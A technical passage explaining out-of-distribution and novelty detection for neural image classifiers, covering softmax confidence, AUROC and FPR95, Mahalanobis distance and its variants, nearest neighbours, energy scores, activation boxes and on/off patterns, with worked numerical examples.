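# Out-of-distribution and novelty detection in neural networks: choosing layers and features

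## What a novelty monitor has to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a trained neural network comes from a different distribution than the network's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), or known. Novelty detection is the narrower case in which the unfamiliar input belongs to a class absent from training. A novelty monitor is a program that runs beside the network and reads its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. The monitor issues a warning when these look unlike the activations that the training data produced. Depending on the application, the system may then ask a human to intervene, move to a safe state, or make no prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

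Medical imaging is a typical case. A model that recognises certain skin lesions may, in the clinic, receive pictures of a different skin condition or of no lesion at all (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023, *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*). Suppose such a model has three classes: moles, melanomas and basal cell carcinomas.

### Why the classifier has no way to answer "none of these"

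The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the known classes, so a classifier whose only classes are mole, melanoma and carcinoma will label a photograph of a tattoo as one of the three. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level. Logits of 9, 5 and 4 give the first class a probability of 97.6%, and so do logits of 1, −3 and −4, although the raw scores are far lower.

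The obvious approach is to warn when the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed MSP as the baseline for the field in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it still has that role. They acknowledged its weakness, reporting that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

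Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, trained a network on three classes of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They plotted its softmax outputs for 1,000 pictures of each known class and 1,000 of an unknown one. With three classes, every output is a point on a triangle. A corner means full confidence in one class, an edge means that one class has probability zero, and the centre means one third each. The unknown class's points tended to lie in the corners and along the edges, like those of the known classes, rather than near the centre as one would hope. A confidence threshold has to be very high to reject such inputs. The experiments used 0.9 and 0.99, and the threshold still performed poorly when the network had few known classes. The plot covers one small network and one choice of classes, so it shows that a network can be confident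 about unknown inputs but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

There is also a theorem for the large family of networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that, under a mild condition on the weights and for almost every input direction, the softmax confidence in one class tends to 1 as the input is scaled up. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the scaling factor grows, the input eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are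 bounded. The theorem still rules out any general guarantee that confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data.

A monitor that relies on softmax confidence can also reject known inputs. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a known input near the boundary between two classes can get a low MSP and be rejected. An unclear mole, for example, could be rejected even though it is still a mole. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute both errors to the same confusion. Softmax confidence reflects uncertainty about which known label fits, but the monitor has to detect whether any of them fits.

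Training an extra class for "anything else" works if the builder can guess what the novel inputs will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### One photograph, from pixels to logits

ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, might receive a skin photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. The first convolutional layer has 64 channels. Each channel slides a small filter over the picture and produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The patterns are simple at this depth. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) describes the usual progression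 from edges and textures to object parts and semantic categories. Deeper in the network, the feature maps become smaller and more numerous, and the last convolutional block outputs 512 maps of 7 × 7. The network averages each map into one number. These 512 numbers are the output of the penultimate layer, and a final linear layer turns them into three logits.

A monitor can read at any of these points. If $f_1, \dots, f_L$ are the layers in order, the activations after layer $l$ are

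$$a_l = (f_l \circ \cdots \circ f_1)(x),$$

and the network computes them anyway. Copying them changes neither the weights nor the prediction. Methods that work on a finished network in this way are called post-hoc, and they need no retraining. They do need access to the network's interior, so they are out of reach for someone who only receives predictions from a remote service. In the arrangement of Henzinger and colleagues the monitor collects the activations during the same pass that produces the prediction. If it accepts the input, the user gets the predicted class, and if it rejects the input, the user gets "do not know".

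One reason to read before the logits is algebraic. If $z$ is the penultimate vector and $W$ is the weight matrix of the final layer, the logits are $Wz$ plus a constant. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a new scoring method, observes that the logits capture only the part of $z$ that lines up with the classifier. In the skin example, $W$ has three rows and 512 columns, so $z$ can vary in at least 509 independent directions without changing the logits. No formula applied to the logits can detect a novel input that is unusual only in those directions.

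### Five choices and a threshold

Someone who builds a monitor for this network has to make five choices. The first is the layer, which determines what information is available. The second is how to pool the layer's output. Its 512 maps of 7 × 7 hold 25,088 numbers, and averaging each map reduces these to 512 but discards where in the picture anything was. The third is whether to keep all 512 dimensions of this feature vector or only some. The fourth is the scoring rule, which turns the vector into a single novelty score using distance from the training data, an energy formula, or comparison with stored activation patterns. The fifth is the reference, the monitor's record of the training data, which can be as small as one average vector per class or as large as the vectors of every training image. The choices interact. For instance, a rule that compares the input with individual training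 images needs a reference that stores those images' vectors.

The monitor decides whether to warn by comparing the score $S(x)$ with a threshold $\lambda$. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, the monitor rejects the input when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. Other authors, including Guglielmo and Masana, use a high score to mean "known", so the inequality is reversed. MSP follows this second convention, and 1 − MSP turns it into a novelty score. Moving $\lambda$ trades missed novelties against false alarms, which are known inputs that the monitor rejects.

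### Kinds of shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in more than one way. Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows. For example, the skin classifier might receive a photograph of psoriasis, which is not one of its classes. Covariate shift is a change in style, quality or recording conditions while the classes stay the same, as when moles and melanomas are photographed at another hospital with a different camera.

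The builder has to decide whether the monitor should warn about the second hospital. Zhang and colleagues treat covariate-shifted inputs as known, because a blurry dog is still a dog, and test whether detectors can accept these inputs while still catching new classes. Li and colleagues add that designers deliberately make classifiers insensitive to such changes, so using a classifier's predictions to detect them works against its design. A clinic might still want a warning about a new camera if the classifier is less accurate on that camera's images.

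Near OOD data resemble the training data closely and far OOD data hardly at all. A picture of psoriasis is near because it still shows a patch of abnormal skin in a clinical close-up, while an accidental photograph of the clinic's car park is far. Benchmarks draw this line differently, which matters when comparing their results. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near OOD data differ from the training data only in class, while far OOD data also differ plainly in style. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, version 1.5 sorts by content, so other photographs of objects are near, while house numbers, textures and scenes are far. Zhang and colleagues found no clear semantic line for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted its OOD sets by how hard they were for existing detectors to detect. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on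 ImageNet-1K partly by definition.

### Two measures, computed by hand

The two most common metrics in the literature are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. A perfect monitor reaches 100%, and random scores give 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

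Suppose that five known skin photographs get novelty scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five novel ones get 0.25, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. AUROC compares every novel score with every known one, which makes 25 pairs. FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the known inputs, which here means all five, so the threshold must be just above 0.70.

| Novel input's score | Known scores below it | Accepted with the threshold just above 0.70? |
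|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | yes |
| 0.60 | 4 of 5 | yes |
| 0.80 | 5 of 5 | no |
| 0.90 | 5 of 5 | no |
| 0.95 | 5 of 5 | no |

The novel input has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 84%. The monitor accepts two of the five novel inputs, so FPR95 is 40%. Removing the known photograph that scored 0.70 raises AUROC only to 90% (18 of 20 pairs), but it lowers the threshold to just above 0.40 and halves FPR95 to 20%. In a real test set of thousands, a single photograph would not have this much effect, but FPR95 would still depend on the few known inputs with the highest scores.

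FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but authors disagree about which inputs are the positives. The definition above treats the known inputs as positive, as do *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD inputs as positive, so the monitor must catch 95% of the novel inputs, and the false positives are known inputs that it rejects. On the ten scores above, catching all five novel inputs requires a threshold of 0.25, which also rejects three of the five known ones, so FPR95 becomes 60%, while AUROC is the same under both conventions.

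*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) compares the two versions and notes that papers citing one another switch between them without saying so. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the same inconsistency, and also found papers that never state which version they use. Even a survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines the measure as OOD inputs mistaken for known ones but then links it to a model's tendency towards false alarms.

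When known inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the miss rate, and the threshold fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. If a clinic takes 1,000 photographs, ten of them novel, a monitor with an FPR95 of 40% catches about six of the ten and raises about 50 false alarms. Lowering FPR95 to zero would catch the other four but would not reduce the number of false alarms.

### How far softmax confidence gets

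MSP ranks inputs better than its misleading percentages suggest. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave the noise images 91% confidence, but it gave real digits even more, so MSP still detected the noise with an AUROC of 90%. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, MSP separated the training classes from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. Data that resembled the training data was harder to detect, and the AUROC was only 61% when a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text was tested against weblogs.

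Those were small networks from 2016. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tested 14 newer models with MSP and three other scores computed from the logits. The average FPR95 was above 60%, so most OOD images passed as known, partly because known images are often ambiguous themselves. For the two ImageNet models that Bitterwolf and colleagues use as an illustration, accepting 95% of known images means accepting every image with a confidence above 0.38, far below the 0.9 and 0.99 in the clothing experiment.

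Scores from inner layers do not necessarily outperform scores from the network's output. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that they typically do, but Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven detection methods across many architectures and found that many had trouble consistently beating maximum softmax probability (MSP), an output score. A monitor can only use differences that the network has kept. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A distance score on its features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because the training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats.

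## Scoring a feature vector against the training data

Common scoring rules differ in what they store and what they assume about the shape of the training data, and they can give conflicting results for the same feature vector.

Two features are enough to see this. Suppose that a layer outputs just two numbers, and that four training images, all of one class, gave the vectors (0, 1), (4, 1), (2, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). The first feature ranges from 0 to 4, the second only from 0.5 to 1.5. Then three new inputs arrive:

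- P = (5, 1) has a first feature slightly above anything in training.
- Q = (2, 2.5) has an average first feature and a second feature well above its training range.
- S = (4, 1.5) has the highest training value of both features at once, a combination that no training vector shows.

### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance from the training mean (2, 1) makes P the most unusual of the three, at 3, ahead of S at 2.1 and Q at 1.5. That ignores how much more the first feature normally varies. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against the spread of the training data in the same direction. If $z$ is the feature vector of an input $x$, $\mu_c$ the mean training vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix, the novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

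$$S(x) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

In the example, dividing by the number of vectors gives a covariance matrix with variances 2 and 0.125 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. P scores 3²/2 = 4.5, Q scores 1.5²/0.125 = 18, and S scores 2²/2 + 0.5²/0.125 = 4. Each training vector scores 2, so all three new inputs lie further out than the training data. Q is by far the furthest because a unit of deviation in the second feature adds sixteen times as much to the score as one in the first.

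Lee and colleagues introduced this detector in 2018, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, where they applied it to several layers and learned a weight for each. According to Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, their version uses one covariance matrix for all classes:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

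$N$ is the number of training images and $y_i$ is the class of image $i$. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) cite the same 2018 paper but write the formula with a separate matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class. The shared matrix is the average of the class matrices, weighted by class size, so the two versions agree only when all the class matrices are equal. Anyone reimplementing the Mahalanobis detector from a citation should check which version the experiment used.

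With a shared covariance matrix, the monitor stores one mean per class and one $d \times d$ matrix for $d$ features. As Müller and Hein explain, the rule then assumes that the vectors of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. If melanomas vary more in appearance than moles, the shared matrix is too narrow for melanomas, which causes false alarms, and too wide for moles, so the monitor misses novel inputs near the moles.

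Separate matrices drop the second assumption, but the monitor must estimate each one from the images of a single class, which is hard in many dimensions. They also introduce a bias. Under a normal distribution, the negative log density of $z$ in class $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma_c,$$

and the minimum-distance score leaves out the second term. A widely spread class has a large $\Sigma_c$, so even remote vectors get small distances to it, and nothing in the score compensates. With a shared matrix the omitted term is the same for every class, and the smallest distance does correspond to the highest density.

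Some monitors measure the distance to the class the network predicted rather than to the nearest class. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which looks for abnormal tissue in microscope images, sets a separate threshold for each predicted class and measures the distance to the predicted class so that both refer to the same class.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

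Ren and colleagues proposed a correction for near OOD inputs in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). As Müller and Hein restate it, the monitor fits one more normal distribution to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the distance to it. With $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ as the mean and covariance of all training vectors together, the score becomes

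$$S(x) = \min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0)\right].$$

The extra storage is one vector and one matrix. Up to constants, the difference is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it measures how much better the general distribution explains the input than the best class does. The ordinary distance measures only how poorly the best class explains the input.

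The four training vectors cannot illustrate this rule, because with a single class the two distributions coincide and every score is zero. Suppose instead that two equally large classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each feature has a variance of 1 within each class. Over the whole training set, the first feature has a variance of 10 and the second has a variance of 1. An input at (0, 0), halfway between the classes, has an ordinary squared distance of 9. An input at (3, 4) has one of 16, so the ordinary rule ranks it as more novel. The relative rule subtracts 0 from the first score and 0.9 + 16 from the second, leaving 9 and −0.9. This reverses the order and gives (3, 4) the same score as an input at the class mean (3, 0).

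Subtracting the second distance thus cancels any deviation in a feature that does not separate the classes. This improves detection when such features are mostly noise, such as lighting that varies between skin photographs, but worsens it when novel inputs differ from the training data in those features.

The measurements are mixed. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the relative distance beats the ordinary one in most settings, with the largest gains on models pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. But on the twelve ImageNet-trained models they tabulate, both distances average an FPR95 of 37.2%. Across 44 ImageNet models, Müller and Hein measured an average FPR95 of 41.8% for the relative distance and 42.5% for the ordinary one. On one ResNet-50 in that set, the relative distance raised FPR95 from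 49.5% to 62.5%.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoided assumptions about the shape of the training data altogether in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). Their monitor keeps the training vectors themselves and scores an input by its distance to the $k$-th nearest of them:

$$S(x) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}$$

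The hat marks a vector that the monitor has scaled to length 1, so only its direction counts. The squared distance between two such vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by angle. A larger $k$ makes the score less dependent on a single unusual training image. Guglielmo and Masana use a variant that averages the distances to the $K$ nearest vectors.

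The rule does assume that closeness means the same thing everywhere. Without the division by length and with $k = 1$, P and Q both lie at a distance of 1 from their nearest training vector, and S at 0.5. Q no longer stands out, because plain distance does not account for the second feature's narrower spread. A distance of 1 is also unremarkable among training vectors this sparse, each of which lies between 1 and 2.1 from its nearest neighbour. With thousands of stored vectors, the gaps would be much smaller and the same deviations might stand out.

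Dividing each vector by its length changes the ranking again. The distances become 0.05 for P, 0.25 for Q and 0.11 for S. P now looks the most familiar because (5, 1) is longer than (4, 1) but points in almost the same direction.

### Energy at any layer

The energy score needs no reference at all. Its usual form takes the logits, but Guglielmo and Masana apply it to the activations $a_l^i$ of any layer $l$:

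$$E_l(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{a_l^i(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a temperature, often 1. When computed from the logits, the energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator, and a high energy suggests a novel input. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, logits of 9, 5 and 4 give an energy of −9.02, while 1, −3 and −4 give −1.02, although both sets have the same softmax output.

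Novel inputs can be expected to have high energy at the logits because training raises the correct class's logit relative to the others. Training does not directly do this to the activations of an inner layer. With $T = 1$, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials lies between the largest activation and that activation plus $\log d$, so the score mostly reflects how strongly the layer responds, which may be more or less than usual for a novel input.

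The training vectors in the example have energies from −4.05 to −1.31. P has an energy of −5.02, Q has −2.97 and S has −4.08. If high energy means novel, P is the most familiar input, and none of the three lies above the training range. If low energy means novel, P is clearly outside the training range and S is barely outside it. Q is near the middle of the range, so it doesn't stand out in either case.

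Guglielmo and Masana found the same problem in real networks. At some layers that separated known from OOD inputs well, the OOD inputs had lower energy. Their layer-by-layer results use whichever direction turned out to be right. An AUROC calculated this way cannot fall below 50%, and it overstates what a builder can achieve without OOD examples to learn the direction from.

### Boxes of minima and maxima

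A box records the smallest and largest value that each neuron took on the training data. Henzinger and colleagues build a set of boxes for every class, in three steps:

1. Run the network on the training images and collect the layer's vectors for the images of the class that the network classifies correctly.
2. Group these vectors with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of several cluster centres. The number of clusters grows until another one brings too little improvement, as judged by a parameter $\tau$.
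3. For each cluster, store the minimum and maximum of every neuron.

At run time the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class and accepts the input if at least one of them contains the vector. Its only distributional assumption is that known inputs stay within the ranges seen in training. Softmax thresholding is a special case in which the box is on the output layer and requires the predicted class's probability to lie between the threshold and 1.

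With a single cluster, the box in the example runs from 0 to 4 in the first feature and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the second. P and Q fall outside it. S is on a corner, so the monitor accepts it. Because a box checks each neuron separately, it can accept combinations of values that never occur together in the training data.

Clustering can remove such empty corners. If (0, 1) and (4, 1) each formed a cluster of their own and the other two vectors formed a third, no box would contain S. But the first two boxes would be single points that reject almost everything, including ordinary new images of the class. Henzinger and colleagues had a milder version of this problem on traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they used a coarser clustering and enlarged every box by 10%.

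The amount by which the box must be enlarged to include a vector can also serve as a score, in place of a yes-or-no answer. Measured from its centre, the example box would have to grow to 1.5 times its size to include P and to three times its size to include Q, so this score ranks them in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five known and five unknown classes, an enlargement of 9% was enough to eliminate false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues took that value from the test results, so it illustrates the trade-off but is not a recommended setting.

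They also tried balls and octagons. Balls did badly because a ball has the same radius for every neuron, while neurons have very different ranges. Octagons add limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, which addresses the corner problem. The training vectors in the example have sums of at most 5, so an octagon would reject S, whose sum is 5.5. On MNIST, boxes at four layers caught more novelties than octagons at one layer, with fewer false alarms. The extra layers favour the boxes, so this comparison doesn't show which shape is better at the same layer. Octagons also take more computation, because the number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons.

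### On/off patterns

Patterns discard even more detail. The monitor replaces each activation with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, then compares the resulting bit string with strings from training. It measures the difference by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, use zero as the threshold, so each bit records whether a ReLU unit was active. For each class, they store the patterns of all correctly classified training images, plus every pattern within Hamming distance $\gamma$ of one of these. They call this set the class's comfort zone. The monitor warns when an input's pattern lies outside the comfort zone of the predicted class.

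In the example, every test vector has two positive features, and so do three of the four training vectors, so a threshold of zero would flag nothing. The training means, 2 and 1, are better thresholds. With them, the training vectors give the patterns 00, 10, 00 and 01. P gives 10 and Q gives 01, both of which occur in training, so the monitor accepts them. It ignores how far their values lie above the thresholds, because a pattern does not record this. S gives 11, which does not occur in training, so with $\gamma = 0$ the monitor flags only S. With $\gamma = 1$ it would accept S too, because 11 differs from 10 in one bit. The treatment of ties also matters, because if a value equal to the threshold counted as "on", the training vector (4, 1) would give 11 and the monitor would accept S. Exact ties are common in real networks because a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever it is inactive.

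The radius $\gamma$ matters a great deal in practice. Cheng and colleagues monitored a layer of 40 neurons in a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images. All the validation images showed known digits, so every warning counts as a false alarm for novelty detection, though some warnings did flag classification errors.

| Radius γ | Images with a warning | Share of these that the network misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
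|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. As the radius grows, warnings become more trustworthy, as Cheng and colleagues emphasise, but the monitor also stops flagging most errors. A radius of 2 admits 820 more patterns around each stored 40-bit pattern. On traffic signs, where they monitored a single class and a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer, warnings fell from 32.92% of validation images at radius 0 to 4.58% at radius 3.

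Cheng and colleagues consider it an advantage for safety certification that a warning occurs only when neither the pattern nor anything within the chosen radius of it appeared in training. Similarly, boxes never reject a vector that was used to build them. Neither guarantee means that a rejected input is novel, since a third of ordinary traffic-sign images can have patterns that never occurred in training.

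Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, turn patterns into a graded score. Their monitor stores the pattern of every training image, whatever its class, and uses the smallest Hamming distance to any of them:

$$S(x) = \min_i \, d_H\big(b(x), b(x_i)\big)$$

Here $b(x)$ is the string of bits for input $x$, and the $x_i$ are the training images. For convolutional layers, the method reduces each feature map to one number, usually its maximum, and then sets the bits using a percentile of the activations as the threshold, so only the stronger channels count as on. Under this rule, S would score 1, and P and Q would score 0.

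In a comparison of many detectors on a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the pattern detector had a higher average AUROC than the Mahalanobis detector, 91.4% against 88.4%, over combinations of seven image datasets. The ranking of the two depended on the training data. The Mahalanobis detector did better on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 88.7% against 83.6%, and the pattern detector did better on those trained on TinyImageNet, with 92.9% against 84.3%. These differences cannot be attributed to the scoring rule alone, because the pattern detector also combined nine layers and used a separate set of OOD images to help choose its layers and percentiles.

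### Why the same layer can look good and bad

The example gives these results:

| Rule | Stored reference | P = (5, 1) | Q = (2, 2.5) | S = (4, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | mean, covariance | 4.5 | 18 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbour, raw vectors | four vectors | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, unit length | four directions | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Energy, $T = 1$ | nothing | −5.02 | −2.97 | −4.08 |
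| One box | two minima, two maxima | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| On/off pattern, radius 0 | patterns 00, 10, 01 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Suppose all novel inputs at some layer resemble Q and known inputs resemble the four training vectors. The Mahalanobis distance gives that layer an AUROC of 100%, because 18 is greater than 2. On/off patterns give it 50%, because every input has a Hamming distance of 0. If the novel inputs resemble S instead, on/off patterns give 100% and the box gives 50%. The layer contains the same information in every case, but the rules detect different kinds of deviation. The Mahalanobis distance detects deviations that are large relative to the usual spread, the box detects values outside a neuron's range, and on/off patterns detect unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

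Müller and Hein scored the penultimate features of SwinV2-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. On NINCO, a set of OOD photographs that its makers checked for stray ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 58.2%, compared with 38.3% for the energy of the logits. The network computes the logits from the penultimate features alone, so this gap does not mean that the logits contain more information about novelty. The distance was a poor way to score those features. After one change to the scoring rule, the same features gave an FPR95 of 31.3%.

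The ranking of the rules can also depend on the OOD data. On these features, nearest neighbours do better than the Mahalanobis distance for pictures of textures, with an FPR95 of 35.4% against 41.5%. They do worse for iNaturalist, which contains wildlife and plant photographs, at 6.8% against 3.5%. A layer that is better than another for one rule and one kind of novelty may therefore not be better for others.

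### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Dividing each feature vector by its length fixed the problem with SwinV2-B. Müller and Hein call this method Mahalanobis++. The monitor normalises the training vectors, computes the class means and shared covariance from them, and normalises each new vector before scoring it. The formula and the amount of storage stay the same, and there is nothing to tune.

When classes differ in typical vector length, a shared covariance matrix can hide novel inputs near the short classes. Suppose two classes have the same number of images and typical lengths of 100 and 400. If they vary equally in angle, a typical deviation in a direction at right angles to both class means might be 1 in the short class and 4 in the long one. The shared variance in that direction is the average of 1 and 16, or 8.5. A typical image of the short class then contributes 1/8.5 = 0.12 to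 the squared distance, and a typical image of the long class contributes 16/8.5 = 1.88. A novel input near the short class with a deviation of 4, four times what is typical there, also contributes only 1.88, because the long class raises the shared variance.

After normalisation, both classes have a typical deviation of 0.01, and the novel input deviates by 0.04. Known images of either class now contribute 1, and the novel input contributes 16.

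Real networks show the same effect. If each class followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the length of its vectors would hardly vary in a space of many dimensions. It would stay close to

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein drew artificial vectors from the distributions that the detector had fitted to SwinV2-B, and their lengths behaved in this way. The lengths of the actual training vectors varied far more, both between classes and within them. Long vectors received high novelty scores and short ones low scores, whether the images were known or novel. When Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of OOD images, detection improved, and when they shortened them, it got worse.

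This also explains why detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance often accept plain black or single-coloured images, which should be the easiest to reject. Such images contain little variation and tend to produce small activations, so their vectors are short. In a test on 17 sets of synthetic images of this sort, a detector failed on a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images at the usual threshold. The ordinary distance failed on 10 sets with SwinV2-B and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained transformer, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none with either model.

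Across all 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. A ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive objective accounts for a noticeable part of this drop, going from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the average gain would be about 6.6 percentage points instead of 7.6. Nearest neighbours, which also use normalised vectors, averaged 48.9%, so normalisation alone does not explain the result, and the covariance matrix still matters. Normalisation helped the relative distance less, lowering its average from 41.8% to 38.9%, so with normalisation the ordinary distance did better than the relative one.

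Three of the 44 models got worse with normalisation. Two are vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, and their vectors already had well-behaved lengths. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variances deviate from the shared variances. Normalisation reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B. For an augreg model, the deviation was already 0.05 and did not change. The third model is an ordinary ResNet-50, which went from 49.5% to 52.0%.

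Normalisation can also discard a useful signal, as the four-point example shows. With unit-length vectors and a new mean and covariance, the squared distances are 1.8 for P, 5.0 for Q and 0.4 for S, while the training vectors score between 1 and 3. Only Q still stands out. P was novel because of its length, which normalisation removes. Some earlier detectors used length itself as the score, on the observation that OOD inputs tend to produce shorter vectors than known ones. Müller and Hein found that this does not hold for networks in general, so length is an unreliable score as well as a nuisance that can distort distances.

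Janiak and colleagues, in the March 2026 version of their paper, treat normalisation as a matter of degree. They replace $z$ with

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}},$$

which keeps the direction and changes the length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. A $\beta$ of 0 leaves the vectors alone, and a $\beta$ of 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varied widely between models and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

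A builder who has no OOD data cannot search directly for the best value of $\beta$, but one proposed method chooses a value using only known images. For each candidate $\beta$ between −2 and 2, the method takes the local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many directions the data vary in around a typical point. It multiplies this by how steeply the variances within classes fall off from the widest direction to the narrowest. It then picks the $\beta$ at which this product has its most pronounced turning point.

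On twelve transformer models, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for raw vectors, 36.0% for unit-length vectors and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. Full normalisation helped much less here than across Müller and Hein's 44 models, which suggests that the gain depends heavily on which networks are tested. It made two of the twelve worse, both vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On the larger model it raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen $\beta$ brought it back to 25.3%. Avoiding such losses is the main practical reason to choose $\beta$, since doing so improves the average over Mahalanobis++ by less than one point.

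Other work keeps the normalised vectors and extends the score. *MM++* (2026) computes one such distance over several layers joined together. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses the distances to all classes instead of only the smallest. A known input tends to lie close to one class and about equally far from the rest, so its distances have a high variance. For example, a known input might have distances of 1, 50 and 50, with a variance of 534, while a novel input might have distances of 30, 40 and 50, with a variance of 67. *MahaVar* adds this variance to the score as a second term, and it outperformed the other Mahalanobis detectors in Kim and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

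Kim and Yoon's theoretical justification assumes that the class means are all equally far apart. For $C$ classes this requires at least $C - 1$ dimensions, or 999 for ImageNet. The transformer ViT-B has 768, and they report that the variance separates known from novel inputs less clearly in that model.

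## Choosing a layer in convolutional image classifiers

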